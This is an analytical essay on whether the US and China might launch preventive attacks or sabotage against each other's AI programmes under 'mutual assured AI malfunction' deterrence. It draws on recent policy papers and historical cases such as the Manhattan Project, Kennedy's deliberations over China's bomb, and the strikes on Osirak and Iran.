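The most obvious reason to doubt that either country would attack the other is that both have nuclear weapons. *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, a 2025 RAND working paper by Burdette and Demelash, sets out the conditions that make preventive attacks more or less likely and applies them to AGI. A revised version, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, examines three scenarios and concludes that the probability of war is low in absolute terms. Rendall and colleagues also find it hard to imagine either country going to war to stop a nuclear-armed rival from doing something that looks harmless.

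Defenders of MAIM can reply that sabotage would usually be far too small to provoke a nuclear response. In his chapter for Kreps and colleagues, Mueller accepts that there must be some level below which an attack carries little or no risk of nuclear retaliation, though nobody knows exactly where it is. Threats of any kind may not deter an attacker that expects to stay hidden. Threatening to damage the attacker's own AI industry may not help either, because a state that is losing the race might gladly accept that loss to inflict a larger one on its rival. So nuclear weapons probably deter missile strikes on data centres much better than they deter covert sabotage, but small attacks can grow into large wars.

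Some leaders might also accept the nuclear risk. Rendall and colleagues note that the United States risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba in 1962, and suggest that a state might do the same to prevent a rival from gaining a decisive strategic advantage. Mueller thinks Chinese leaders facing a decisive loss in the race to AGI could feel a strategic desperation similar to the one that led Japan to start a disastrous war in 1941.

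Burdette and Demelash's other main conclusion is that a preventive attack is more likely to come from a state trying to preserve its monopoly on AGI than from a state that is behind. This is awkward for MAIM, because the usual assumption is that the state that is behind attacks the one that is ahead. One plausible reason for their finding is that the monopolist knows what AGI is worth and can use it to plan the attack, while the state that is behind has to act on a guess. If Burdette and Demelash are right, the danger continues after one state has won the race, and the winner's fear of losing its position matters as well as the loser's fear of domination.

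A state could also attack AI facilities for reasons that have little to do with either fear. Taiwan produces much of the world's supply of advanced chips, and Rendall and colleagues think an AI race would make a crisis there more likely to end in war. Mueller notes that either side in such a war might attack the other's AI industry simply to weaken its economy or armed forces. Such an attack would be weak evidence about whether anyone expected superintelligence to concentrate power.

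### What sabotage could achieve

Mazarr, who criticised MAIM in an earlier essay with Iskander Rehman and Mueller, doubts that the threat is credible. According to Mazarr, neither country could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. Mueller thinks the size and diversity of the American AI industry make it hard to attack effectively.

Cyberattacks might avoid this problem, but Rendall and colleagues consider it unclear whether they would work. They cite several writers who disagree about MAIM. Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney titled their 2025 essay "Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work." David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which works on the dangers of advanced AI, tried to identify what would have to change for MAIM to work as a deterrent. Even a successful attack might only delay the developer, which would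 keep its researchers and most of what they had learned, and could try again.

Delaying a rival's AI programme may be enough for an attacker, which could use the time to catch up, negotiate or protect its nuclear forces. In the earlier example, state A fears that state B will soon have decisive AI. Suppose a covert attack has a 30 percent chance of postponing B's breakthrough by two periods, and A keeps half of the good, worth 0.5, in each period. The attack is then worth 0.3 × 2 × 0.5 = 0.3 to A, even though it will probably fail and cannot prevent the breakthrough. If the attack has almost no other downside, A should try it. But if it could also start a nuclear war that would reduce A's payoff by 10, it is worth trying only if the chance of war is below 3 percent.

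Mueller makes the same point about deterrence in general. Making an attack less likely to succeed deters an enemy only if attacking is expensive, and some ways of attacking AI projects need very little investment.

This gives more support to the claim that states would attack than to the claim that MAIM would keep the peace. If sabotage is cheap but usually fails or only delays a programme, governments may attempt it often without persuading anyone to give up. The race would then continue under constant sabotage instead of ending in a stalemate. For MAIM to work, sabotage has to be cheap and safe enough that a rival would use it, and damaging enough that a developer sees no point in continuing.

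The Lowy Institute essay goes further and calls deterrence a delusion. It argues that an enormous advantage for whoever gets AGI first turns a stalemate into a race, in which each side would launch an unfinished and unsafe system to keep the other from deploying first. The threat of sabotage could add to this pressure if finishing first made a country safe from retaliation. However, a developer can finish before it is sabotaged only if its rival notices too late or can't act in time.

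Writers also disagree about what governments should do in the meantime. Under MAIM, each side's data centres should stay vulnerable, since a protected project could safely bid for monopoly. Frelinger and Mueller instead recommend that the United States make its AI industry more resilient and prepare to counter rivals' AI-enabled forces, without trying to win the race or slow it down. Attacking would then be less tempting because it would achieve less. Mueller accepts that deliberate vulnerability could reassure China, but points out that it would be hard to arrange because the American industry is large, has many spare parts and belongs mostly to private companies.

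### Red lines that nobody can see

Progress in AI mostly consists of code, data and test results, which are much harder to photograph than the Soviet missiles that American spy planes photographed in Cuba. Mazarr doubts that intelligence about a rival's progress would be reliable enough to justify a war, partly because there is no obvious threshold at which to attack. Rendall and colleagues add that even published measurements of what AI can do are imprecise and often wrong.

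A threat to attack has little effect if nobody knows what would trigger it. The developer can't tell what to avoid, and the state making the threat may strike too early or too late. Mueller thinks even a clear trigger has a drawback, since an opponent can safely do anything just short of it, whereas a vaguer threat might have made the opponent more cautious.

Hendrycks and colleagues answer that most AI companies are easy to spy on. *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, published by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, also predicts that China will follow American AI closely and that American security probably could not prevent this. So if American superintelligence would leave China powerless, Chinese leaders would probably find out. But, as Katzke and Futerman pointed out, a rival that can steal the system is also less tempted to attack.

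In another chapter for Kreps and colleagues, Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI, gives a different answer. He doubts that outward signs alone could reveal what a data centre is doing. But a chip can only do so many calculations per second, so inspectors could require a country to account for how it used its computing power and look for large unexplained amounts. Brundage would reserve military threats for extreme breaches of agreed safety standards. A country would then know in advance what it must not do, which it cannot know if a rival might strike whenever the rival feels too far behind.

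Such standards would need the kind of agreement that MAIM is supposed to do without. Hendrycks and colleagues would reply that the threat of sabotage gives states the leverage to demand inspections. That may work once both governments take the threat seriously. Until then, each has to guess what the other is building and how much AI development the other would tolerate.

### Whether nuclear deterrents would survive

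Fearon questions the fear that would motivate an attack. He argues in his chapter that a state could escape nuclear retaliation only with a strike that destroyed all of its enemy's nuclear weapons or with a nearly perfect defence, and that AGI is unlikely to provide either.

To carry out a disarming strike, an attacker would have to find and destroy the defender's submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and hidden weapons at about the same time. Thousands of uncertain steps would all have to go right on the first attempt. The defender could make this harder by adding decoys or choosing positions at random, since even a superintelligence can't predict a coin toss without detailed information about it. If AI made submarines easy to find in the oceans, the United States could move its missile submarines to Lake Superior, Russia to Lake Baikal and China to Lake Qinghai. Fearon also cites Edward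 Geist, a RAND researcher, who argues that combining all the sensor data needed to find every weapon may be impossible for any computer.

A perfect defence would be even harder to build. Missiles can change course unpredictably and travel with decoys, and states can deliver nuclear weapons without missiles. Russia has been developing a nuclear-powered torpedo to do this, partly because of American missile defence.

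Fearon says nuclear weapons changed great-power conflict from a wrestling match, which the stronger side wins, into an auction. A weaker side can win the auction if it cares more and is willing to run a greater risk of nuclear war. Getting AGI first would therefore not be enough to make an enemy submit, because a country with superior AI would still have to worry about how much risk its enemy would accept.

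Rendall and colleagues are less confident. They cite two writers who attribute godlike powers to superintelligence, and suggest that humans speculating about whether it could disarm a nuclear power might be like gorillas wondering how humans could defeat them. An outcome is not improbable just because it is hard to imagine. Fearon admits he has no answer to a system that could brainwash a country's leaders, but he thinks this fanciful and doubts that nuclear weapons would be among the top five problems if it happened.

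Lack of time may be a bigger problem for Fearon's argument. Decoys and new submarine bases take years to build. States could adapt their forces if superintelligence developed gradually, but an intelligence explosion might give them only months. Fearon acknowledges that how quickly states responded would depend on politics and organisation. His argument is therefore much more reassuring if governments start protecting their nuclear forces early.

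Brundage warns that a state may feel it has to strike first if its leaders think its deterrent is about to fail. Fearon considers a planned attack of this kind unlikely. He worries more about a crisis in which each side fears that the other will strike first, and about the costly and dangerous arms build-ups that could follow if AI made nuclear forces even somewhat easier to destroy.

Secure nuclear forces would also not protect a country from an AI that escaped its developer's control. Fearon writes that he has no considered view on that danger. A government that accepted his whole argument about war could still want to sabotage a rival's project for fear of an accident.

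### Leaders who do not believe in superintelligence

Rendall and colleagues suggest that the risk of an attack may be low now simply because few leaders take superintelligence seriously. They think a government would be more likely to risk nuclear war if it became evident that a rival's leading AI systems were undergoing an intelligence explosion.

MAIM would also fail if Chinese leaders didn't expect superintelligence, because they would have no reason to sabotage an American project to build it, and the Americans would have nothing to fear from trying. IAPS notes that more of the influential people in China than in the United States seem to doubt that today's large language models will lead to superintelligence. If these sceptics are wrong, China might realise late that it is losing and have to choose between attacking and submitting, with little time to arrange anything better.

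In his newsletter Import AI (2025), Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, reads the RAND research as showing that the race makes war more likely if people believe in powerful AI. In his view, experts who explain the technology to governments could therefore increase the danger, but those who keep quiet would have to hope that it brings stability when it arrives.

Mueller advises the United States not to exaggerate how much military power AGI would bring, though he notes that AI companies have strong incentives to overstate it to attract investment. His advice is sensible if such claims are exaggerated, but if they are true, playing them down is riskier, because leaders would also hear less about the danger of losing control of AI. They might also learn the truth suddenly, during an intelligence explosion, whereas a warning several years earlier would have given them time to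 set up inspections and protect their nuclear forces.

### Whether speed makes an attack less likely

Kreps thinks a faster and more open race could be safer. She compares the uncertain years before AGI with 1945 to 1962, when the United States and the Soviet Union knew little about each other's capabilities and intentions and went through crises in Korea, Berlin and Cuba. She also thinks that once AGI exists, governments could use it to predict how a rival would interpret a blockade or sanctions, and that rivals whose systems gave similar forecasts would be less likely to surprise each other. She acknowledges that such systems could make mistakes, or amplify the mistakes of officials who trust them too much.

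Her conclusion depends on openness as well as speed. She assumes that governments can follow one another's progress through test results and how much computing power developers use. She admits that a state may lose out if it is open and its rival is not. If both raced in secret, they would lack the shared understanding that is supposed to make speed safe.

Brundage argues in the same volume that speed is the danger, because companies and countries in a hurry cut corners on safety. Kreps and Brundage disagree partly because their timelines differ. Kreps put full AGI 15 to 30 years away, so going faster could still leave plenty of time. Brundage, also writing in 2025, expected AI to do almost every economically valuable computer task better and more cheaply than people by the end of 2027. Powell's model gives another reason for caution about speed, because war becomes more likely when a given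 shift of power happens all at once. A faster race might produce fewer misunderstandings but still give a declining state a stronger reason to attack.

Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his work on nanotechnology, thinks that lasting uncertainty favours cooperation. If two governments each have an even chance of winning or losing everything, the gamble is worth as much on average as an equal split, but a government that cares mainly about its security will prefer the split. A government that becomes confident it will win has less reason to share. In their chapter for Kreps and colleagues, Vaynman and Volpe similarly expect enough doubt about the size and duration of any lead to make drastic action look less attractive.

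Drexler and Kreps can both be right, because they describe different kinds of uncertainty. A government that doesn't know who will win has a reason to be careful, but one that doesn't know what its rival has built or will tolerate may provoke that rival by accident. A government is probably in the worst position when it is sure it is losing and doesn't know what the winner will do.

### Where the disagreement lies

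Much of the disagreement about whether a state would attack comes from uncertainty about how clearly governments will be able to see one another's AI progress. Good information would prevent attacks based on false alarms and make the threat behind MAIM more credible. But if a rival's intelligence explosion were real, good information would also confirm it, and that is when Rendall and colleagues most fear an attack. Whether better information prevents more attacks than it causes therefore depends largely on whether rivals are in fact making alarming progress.

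A government that fears a rival's AI programme has more alternatives to attacking it if power shifts slowly. If the shift took ten years, the government could copy its rival, negotiate or rebuild its nuclear forces, but if it took one year, sabotage might be the only option that worked in time. Hendrycks and colleagues' case is therefore strongest for a sudden intelligence explosion and much weaker for gradual progress.

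If nuclear forces can survive superintelligence, and leaders trust them to, states have much less reason to fear conquest. Governments can work on this now, and Fearon's measures would be useful even if superintelligence never came. States would still fear a runaway AI, or a rival that could bully others without invading them.

A state's belief about whether it is losing the AI race could change faster than the other factors that affect whether it would attack. New submarine bases take years to build, but stolen test results might convince a government in a week that it was about to lose.

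## What states did when they expected a rival to gain a decisive weapon

Several governments since 1939 have believed that a rival was close to getting a weapon, usually a nuclear one, that would transform the balance of power between them. Historians can now read many of the war plans, minutes and records of private conversations from the older cases, so they can often tell whether leaders acted out of fear or only cited it afterwards. But the cases are too few and too different from one another to show how often such fear leads to an attack.

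### The feared German bomb

In 1938 the chemists Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann discovered nuclear fission in Berlin. Physicists who had fled the Nazis soon worried that Germany would use it to build a bomb. In August 1939 Albert Einstein signed a letter, written largely by the Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard, warning President Roosevelt that such bombs might be possible and that Germany had stopped selling uranium from the Czech mines it had seized. Roosevelt had only a forecast of the weapon to go on, as governments do with superintelligence today.

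The United States and Britain raced to build an atomic bomb before Germany, and the Manhattan Project tested one in July 1945. The Allies also attacked Germany's supply of heavy water, which German scientists wanted for a reactor. Norwegian commandos blew up equipment at the plant in Norway that made it in February 1943, and American bombers hit the plant that November. These attacks added little risk because the Allies were already at war with Germany.

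The fear of a German bomb was reasonable but mistaken. German officials had decided in 1942 not to attempt a bomb on an industrial scale, and in November 1944 Allied investigators found papers in Strasbourg that showed how little progress Germany had made. The physicist Joseph Rotblat left the Manhattan Project once he learned that there was no German bomb. Almost everyone else stayed, and the United States used the bomb against Japan in August 1945. Fear of Germany had started the race, but by the time it faded, the project had a large staff, the war in the Pacific was still going on, and the Soviet Union was a future rival. An AI race started by fear may also continue after the fear is corrected.

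### Preventive war against the Soviet Union

From 1945 the United States was the only country with atomic bombs, and its leaders knew this monopoly would not last. Some officers wanted to use the advantage while they had it. One general said, "If you want to prevent getting hit, hit." They reasoned that no defence could stop every bomber, so the safest course was to destroy the enemy's bombers before they took off (Gentile 2000, *Planning for Preventive War, 1945–1950*).

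According to the historian David Holloway, a committee set up by the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the American armed services, concluded in May 1949 that dropping atomic bombs on seventy Soviet cities would not be enough to win a war. The Soviet army could still have marched into Western Europe.

The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949, earlier than most American forecasts. In January 1950 President Truman responded by deciding to go ahead with the hydrogen bomb and ordering a review of strategy, which a team led by the State Department official Paul Nitze finished in April. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Nitze's "Bludgeon"* describes the resulting paper, NSC-68, as the intellectual basis for a vast military build-up. Fear of the Soviet bomb was only part of the reason for the build-up. The Soviet blockade of Berlin and the Communist victory in China had also alarmed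 Truman, and the Korean War, which began in June 1950, made Congress much more willing to fund it.

Nitze's team considered preventive war but rejected it because they thought that an atomic attack would not make Moscow surrender and that many Americans would find it repugnant. Yet the military balance was about as favourable to the United States as it would ever be. In June 1950 the United States had nearly 300 atomic bombs and more than 260 aircraft that could deliver them, while the Soviet Union could reach America only by sending bombers on one-way missions or smuggling bombs into harbours on merchant ships.

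In September 1953 President Eisenhower asked his secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, whether their duty to future generations might require them to start a war at the best available moment. The historian Marc Trachtenberg argued in *A "Wasting Asset"* (1988/89) that such thinking was widespread in the American government in these years. At the end of 1954 Eisenhower approved a policy that ruled out preventive war.

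American officials were right that the Soviet Union would get the bomb, but the nuclear attack that some of them feared never came. The American monopoly was also less useful than one might have expected, since it did not stop Stalin from blockading Berlin in 1948, when he had no atomic bombs. A country can be far ahead in a decisive technology and still be unable to dominate its rival, though superintelligence might give its owner more power than Truman got from a few hundred bombs.

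### Kennedy, Johnson and the Chinese bomb

The American response to China's nuclear programme is the best documented of these cases. Burr and Richelson (2000) reconstruct it from declassified papers in *Whether to "Strangle the Baby in the Cradle"*. President Kennedy and his officials worried that a Chinese bomb would impress China's neighbours, who might loosen their ties with Washington, and that India, Japan and others would want bombs of their own. These worries were enough to make Kennedy consider an attack, though he did not expect China to conquer the United States. One adviser recalled that Kennedy thought a Chinese nuclear test was likely to be the worst event of the 1960s. In January 1963 his national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, told the director of the CIA that the president found the prospect intolerable and that the United States should be prepared to act.

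That April the Joint Chiefs sent the Pentagon's civilian leaders a list of ways to coerce China, including sabotage, a naval blockade, an invasion by the Chinese Nationalists from Taiwan, conventional air attacks on nuclear facilities, and the use of a tactical nuclear weapon. But General Curtis LeMay, who signed the covering memo, called overt force unrealistic because China might retaliate, the fighting might spread, and foreign opinion would be hard to win over. He thought using force could go much better if the Soviet Union took part or at least consented.

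In July 1963 Kennedy told his envoy to Moscow, Averell Harriman, to find out whether the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, would act against China's nuclear weapons programme or accept American action. Khrushchev showed no interest, and said that having the bomb would make China more restrained.

The Americans then looked for ways to act without the Soviets. The Joint Chiefs planned a conventional air attack, but it needed so many flights that they suggested studying a nuclear one instead. In September Chiang Ching-kuo, the son of Taiwan's leader, proposed sending commandos. Kennedy had approved the failed landing by exiles at the Bay of Pigs in Cuba and did not want another operation based on hope. He asked Chiang whether planes could carry 300 to 500 men to a site as remote as Baotou, in northern China, without being shot down.

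Meanwhile Robert Johnson, a State Department planner, concluded in 1963 that a Chinese bomb would not change the balance of power in Asia, because the United States could devastate China and China could not do the same in return. In April 1964 he finished a study of possible attacks on China's nuclear facilities and concluded that an attack would probably delay the programme by only four or five years. American intelligence might have missed some of the facilities, and China would probably rebuild underground. China might also retaliate against Taiwan or American bases, and much of the world would blame the United States.

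In September 1964 President Lyndon Johnson accepted his advisers' view that it would be better to let China test a bomb than to attack without provocation. He allowed one more approach to Moscow, but the Soviet ambassador told Bundy that Chinese nuclear weapons did not matter to either of their countries. China tested its bomb on 16 October.

Kennedy and Lyndon Johnson both faced the prospect of a Chinese nuclear bomb, but Kennedy was more alarmed and did more to explore an attack. The comparison is about as close as history comes to a test of whether fear of a rival's weapon itself affects what a state does. One White House aide made the connection at the time, telling Bundy that if Robert Johnson was right about China's caution, there was less reason to attack. The test is imperfect because Lyndon Johnson was also running for election as the peace candidate, wanted to keep China out of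 the Vietnam War, and knew that the Soviets had already refused to help.

American intelligence was badly wrong about China's nuclear programme. China's first bomb used enriched uranium, but American analysts assumed it would use plutonium and mistook a plant at Baotou for the reactor that would make it. The plant at Lanzhou that supplied the uranium was already working in early 1964, when the analysts thought it was far from complete. A commando raid on Baotou that year would have left the uranium plant intact. China tested the bomb on 16 October 1964, one day after CIA scientists predicted a test within six to eight months. The Americans made these mistakes about large factories, which are much easier to watch than progress in AI.

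Burr and Richelson conclude that forecasts that China would be cautious were far more accurate than Kennedy's fears, and that an attack would undoubtedly have done more harm than good. Kennedy's worry that nuclear weapons would spread was better founded, since India tested a nuclear device in 1974. But President Nixon came to see China's nuclear potential as a reason to improve relations with it.

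Bundy later dismissed the discussions of an attack as "talk, not serious planning or real intent." The documents that contradict him stayed secret for decades. Outsiders would probably not know if a government were now considering an attack on a rival's AI programme.

### The missile gap

In October 1957 the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, with a rocket that could also carry a nuclear warhead to the United States. Many Americans concluded that the Soviets were building long-range missiles much faster than the United States was. In early 1960, one official estimate was that the Soviets would have 140 to 200 such missiles by mid-1961. Kennedy made this "missile gap" a theme of his presidential campaign.

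In September 1961, after satellites had photographed much of the Soviet Union, American intelligence cut its estimate of Soviet intercontinental missiles to between 10 and 25. The United States was ahead. Kennedy's administration kept building anyway and settled on a force of 1,000 Minuteman missiles. As with the Manhattan Project, the build-up continued after the belief that had done most to justify it was disproved. The false belief in a Soviet lead had helped give Khrushchev a real reason to fear inferiority, which was probably one of his motives for putting missiles in Cuba in 1962.

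The better information also made an attack look more feasible. During a crisis over Berlin in September 1961, the White House aide Carl Kaysen outlined a limited first strike against the small Soviet force, but Kennedy did not order one. The Americans had mainly wanted to build more missiles when they thought they were behind, but at least some of them considered a strike to disarm the Soviet Union once they knew they were ahead.

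### Attacks on Iraq and Iran

On 7 June 1981 Israeli aircraft destroyed Osirak, a nuclear reactor that France had built near Baghdad. Prime Minister Menachem Begin said that Iraq intended to use it to make bombs that could destroy Israel, and that Israel would not allow any enemy to develop weapons of mass destruction. Iraq was busy fighting Iran and did not retaliate. The UN Security Council unanimously condemned Israel but imposed no sanctions.

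Saddam Hussein, Iraq's ruler, wanted nuclear weapons. Experts still disagree about whether he could have made them with the Osirak reactor, since French technicians worked there and international inspectors visited. After Israel destroyed it, he began a larger secret programme, which inspectors uncovered only after the Gulf War of 1991.

In *Preventive War*, the political scientist Jack Levy writes that even a limited shift in power can lead to an attack if it crosses an important threshold, such as a rival getting nuclear weapons. His examples are Israel's strikes on Osirak and, in 2007, on a Syrian facility. Begin could attack Osirak before the reactor started up, when bombing it would not spread radiation. Mazarr pointed out that AI progress offers no such obvious moment to strike.

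Israel attacked Iran on 13 June 2025, bombing nuclear sites and killing senior officers and nuclear scientists. Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu said that Iran could produce a nuclear weapon within a year, perhaps within months. The United States joined on 22 June by bombing three sites. President Trump said the aim was to destroy Iran's capacity to enrich uranium and end its nuclear threat. International inspectors had reported that Iran held more than 400 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 percent, not far below weapons grade. But American intelligence officials had said in March that Iran was not building a bomb.

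Israeli officials called their attack on Iran preemptive, but they described the danger as a weapon that Iran did not yet have, which makes the attack preventive. Nobody can now know whether Iran would have built that weapon. A leader who orders a preventive attack because of a wrong prediction may never learn that it was wrong, because the attack changes what would have happened.

In 2026 the United States and Israel went to war with Iran again. In *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, a Hoover Institution working paper, the historian Niall Ferguson (2026) writes that, according to the Pentagon, the Americans hit more than 2,000 targets in the first four days. Iran's supreme leader was among the dead. A campaign on that scale aims at more than nuclear facilities, so it is weaker evidence than the 2025 strikes of how governments respond to the fear of a future bomb.

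Iran responded by closing the Strait of Hormuz with threats, mines and a few drones. By June, Ferguson was writing that the Americans could not reopen it without unacceptable losses. Even a much weaker enemy can harm an attacker in ways the attacker did not plan for.

### Statistics on attacks against nuclear programmes

States that feared a rival's nuclear programme have attacked it less often than these famous cases might suggest. The political scientist Matthew Fuhrmann, in *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs*, counts more than a dozen attacks since 1941 on nuclear facilities or materials in countries without nuclear weapons. He calls such attacks relatively rare but says governments have seriously considered them on a number of other occasions.

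*Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace* (Fuhrmann and Kreps, 2010) compares every case between 1941 and 2000 in which a country attacked another's nuclear facilities, or seriously considered it, with cases in which a country could have attacked but did not. Attacks and serious plans were more likely if the two countries had fought before, if the country developing the weapon was highly autocratic, and if the two had very different foreign policies.

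Fuhrmann and Kreps estimate the effect of earlier violent conflict at 2.845, with a standard error of 1.006. This figure is not a probability. If earlier fighting made no difference, an estimate this far from zero would turn up only about five times in a thousand. Another team later reran the calculation with the original data and code and got the same numbers, which confirms the arithmetic but doesn't show that the explanation is right.

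Fuhrmann and Kreps found little sign that the prospect of retaliation or international condemnation deters attackers, and they conclude that states will accept serious consequences if a particular country's bomb seems threatening enough. LeMay and Robert Johnson both gave retaliation and foreign opinion as reasons not to attack China, but this need not contradict the finding, because the study covers serious planning as well as actual strikes, and Kennedy did plan seriously. Fear may be enough to make a government plan an attack even if the likely consequences later stop it from carrying one out.

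The United States and China met all three conditions in 1963. They had fought in Korea ten years earlier, Mao was a dictator, and the two governments disagreed about almost everything. Yet no attack occurred. The conditions make an attack more likely, but still far from probable.

If the same conditions applied to AI, an American attack on a Chinese project would be more likely than the reverse, because China is more autocratic. This extrapolation is very rough, since the study is about targets without nuclear weapons and China has had them since 1964.

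### Whether arms races lead to war

Other researchers have studied whether arms races make war more likely, regardless of what started them. In *Arms Races and Escalation* (1979), Michael Wallace examined 99 serious disputes between major powers. In 28 of them, both sides had been arming rapidly, and 23 of these (82 percent) ended in war. Of the 71 disputes without an arms race, 3 (4 percent) ended in war.

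Hardly anyone now takes the difference at face value. Wallace split the two world wars into many separate disputes between pairs of countries, so a few large wars supplied much of his evidence. Paul Diehl later coded the build-ups and wars differently and found little connection. Susan Sample ran more careful tests in *Arms Races and Dispute Escalation* (1997) and found that disputes were more likely to escalate if both sides had been building up their arms. In later work she found that this held for major powers before the Second World War but not after. Nuclear weapons are the obvious explanation, though the period after 1945 differs in other ways too.

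All these studies start with disputes that had already broken out, so they would miss any disputes that arms races deterred. Gibler, Rider and Hutchison (2005), in *Taking Arms Against a Sea of Troubles*, avoided this by starting with long-standing rivals, including those not in a dispute. They counted an arms race when both rivals increased military spending or troop numbers by at least 8 percent a year for three years running. Rivals in an arms race were more likely to get into disputes and to go to war.

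These studies give reasonable evidence that arms races and war occur together, but not strong evidence that arms races cause war. Governments arm when they expect to fight, so an arms race may often be a sign of existing danger. The studies also measure military spending, which differs from AI investment such as a company building a data centre to sell software. There are too few cases of AI races to test whether the result applies to them.

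### When fear led to racing and when to attack

| Feared weapon | Did the fearful side race? | Did it attack? | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| German bomb, 1939–45 | yes | yes, in a war already under way | Germany never came close |
| Soviet bomb, 1945–54 | yes | no | The Soviets got the bomb but did not use it |
| Soviet missiles, 1957–61 | yes | no | The United States was ahead |
| Chinese bomb, 1960–64 | little, being far ahead | no | China got the bomb and was fairly cautious |
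| Iraqi bomb, 1981 | no | yes | Iraq started a larger secret programme |
| Iranian bomb, 2025 | no | yes | A second war followed within a year |

Fear led states to race in three of the six cases and to attack in three, but only two of the attacks began in peacetime. Israel and the United States attacked countries that had no nuclear weapons and could do only limited damage to Israeli or American territory. The United States also planned and debated strikes on the Soviet Union and China, which had huge armies close to American allies, but did not attack either.

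In both peacetime cases, the attackers were also already ahead. The United States had nuclear weapons, Israel almost certainly had them by 1981, and both were trying to keep a rival from getting them. This fits Burdette and Demelash's view that a state protecting a monopoly is more likely to attack than a state that is behind.

The countries that were behind mostly tried to catch up. The United States had the bomb for four years before the Soviet Union did, and Stalin responded with spies and a crash programme. Mao decided to build a bomb in January 1955, during a confrontation with the United States over islands near Taiwan, and Burr and Richelson note that the later deployment of American nuclear weapons on Taiwan strengthened his belief that he had been right. These cases are evidence against the idea that a country losing the AI race would sabotage the leader. Hendrycks and colleagues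 could answer that Stalin and Mao had time to catch up, while a country facing an intelligence explosion might not.

American leaders held back from attacking because they doubted that an attack would work, feared for their allies, worried about opinion at home and abroad, and could stay ahead by building more weapons. In the China case, some of them also decided that the weapon was less dangerous than they had thought. A government that believed superintelligence would give its rival permanent control could not easily reach the same conclusion. But it would still have to ask whether an attack would work, and Robert Johnson's objections, that an attack could miss targets and that the rival could recover quickly, apply at least as well to AI.

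### Ferguson's comparison with the atomic monopoly

Ferguson compares the present to the years from August 1945 to August 1949, when only the United States had the atomic bomb. He points to Mythos, a model from the American company Anthropic that found serious flaws in widely used software, including one that had gone unnoticed for 27 years. He thinks Chinese leaders could reasonably fear a disastrous cyberattack while only the United States has such a model, and that they might act first.

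Ferguson thinks China's most obvious move would be to take control of the seas around Taiwan and of TSMC, which makes the island's advanced chips. China might be able to do this without invading, by claiming the right to collect customs duties on Taiwan's imports and daring the United States to resist. Ferguson calls this preemptive, but that is accurate only if Xi Jinping expects an American attack soon.

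Ferguson admits that the analogy is imperfect. It also supports his prediction less well than he suggests, because Stalin did not attack during the American monopoly. Ferguson answers that Truman showed striking restraint and today's American leaders do not, so Xi has more to fear. That is possible, but Stalin can hardly have been confident of Truman's restraint after Hiroshima. Stalin was probably cautious more because the Soviet Union was weak, and China is also weaker than the United States in some important ways.

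Anthropic estimated that others would match Mythos within six to eighteen months, and Ferguson thinks another American company may already have done so. A lead this short gives China a reason to improve its cyber defences and wait. Such a lead would justify seizing Taiwan only if Chinese leaders expected an attack in the meantime, or expected the next American model to make the lead permanent.

He draws a more hopeful lesson from the 1970s, when the superpowers agreed to limit their nuclear arsenals, and proposes a similar agreement on AI. He acknowledges that the Soviets were not ready to negotiate until they had caught up, but argues that China should negotiate now because it is behind and therefore vulnerable. The Soviet precedent suggests that being behind is instead a reason to wait, because a country in that position has good reason to suspect that any limit would lock in its rival's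 lead.

### Known weapons and forecast ones

These cases are famous partly because someone attacked or nearly did, so they exaggerate how often fear leads to drastic action. Britain tested a bomb in 1952 and France in 1960, and neither test led the other nuclear powers to plan anything like the operations Kennedy considered against China. A fair sample would also include the times when leaders heard that a rival might gain a decisive weapon and decided to do nothing, but such decisions leave few records.

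After August 1945 every government knew what an atomic bomb could do to a city, but no one has seen what superintelligence can do. Leaders may find it easier to dismiss the danger as a result, but they would find it harder to reassure themselves by comparing the damage each side could do to the other, as Robert Johnson did with his colleagues.

The Manhattan Project is the closest match to AI in this respect, because Roosevelt acted on a prediction by scientists before anyone had built the weapon. The scientists correctly predicted that an atomic bomb was possible, but they overestimated how close Germany was to building one. Governments could likewise be right about what AI will be able to do, but race to build it because they overestimate a rival's progress.

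## Earlier fears of tyranny through technology

Before anyone worried about superintelligence, writers expected aircraft, and later atomic bombs, to make one government or elite impossible to overthrow. Their books and articles show what people who believed this recommended, and we can now check many of their predictions. But few of these writers held high office, so their work is only weak evidence of why governments acted as they did.

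Many of them thought the danger was war rather than unbeatable power, and that whoever had such power could end war.

### An air force that nobody could resist

In 1912 Rudyard Kipling published a story set in 2150, in which an Aerial Board of Control rules the world because nobody else has aircraft. The story's slogan is "Transportation is Civilisation. Democracy is Disease." *World police for world peace* (Holman, 2009) describes how British politicians and campaigners later seriously proposed a world air force.

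After the First World War many Britons came to believe in the "knock-out blow," the theory that hundreds or thousands of bombers would attack London and other cities without warning, perhaps killing millions, and that Britain would collapse within days or weeks. Brigadier-General P.R.C. Groves popularised the theory in *The Times* in 1922. Ten years later Stanley Baldwin, a former prime minister, told the House of Commons that "the bomber will always get through."

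People who accepted the theory disagreed about what to do. Groves and other mostly conservative writers wanted Britain to match the largest air force that could reach it. Many on the left wanted disarmament. Others wanted to give air power to an international body, usually the League of Nations. Baldwin spoke favourably, though without much hope, of abolishing air forces and putting civil aviation under international control. Civil aviation mattered because a country could use it as the basis of a wartime bomber fleet, as Groves wanted Britain to do.

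The psychologist William McDougall argued in 1927 that if nations disbanded their air forces, a fairly small international one could keep the peace, since "resistance to it would be hopeless." David Davies, a philanthropist and former Liberal MP, founded an organisation in 1932 to campaign for an international police force. He wanted the force to be stronger than any possible enemy, including the United States and the Soviet Union, but to have no power over its members' domestic affairs. It is hard to see who could have enforced that limit on a force designed to overpower any state. Davies's plan had the same commitment problem as a promise of restraint from a country with superintelligence.

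H.G. Wells was willing to accept absolute power, assuming it would be temporary and in good hands. In his novel *The Shape of Things to Come* (1933), airmen who control the world's transport set up a dictatorship after a long war, and it eventually gives way to a peaceful utopia. *Silicon Sovereigns* (2026), a review essay on technology and international law, credits the book and the film based on it with popularising the idea of international control of aviation.

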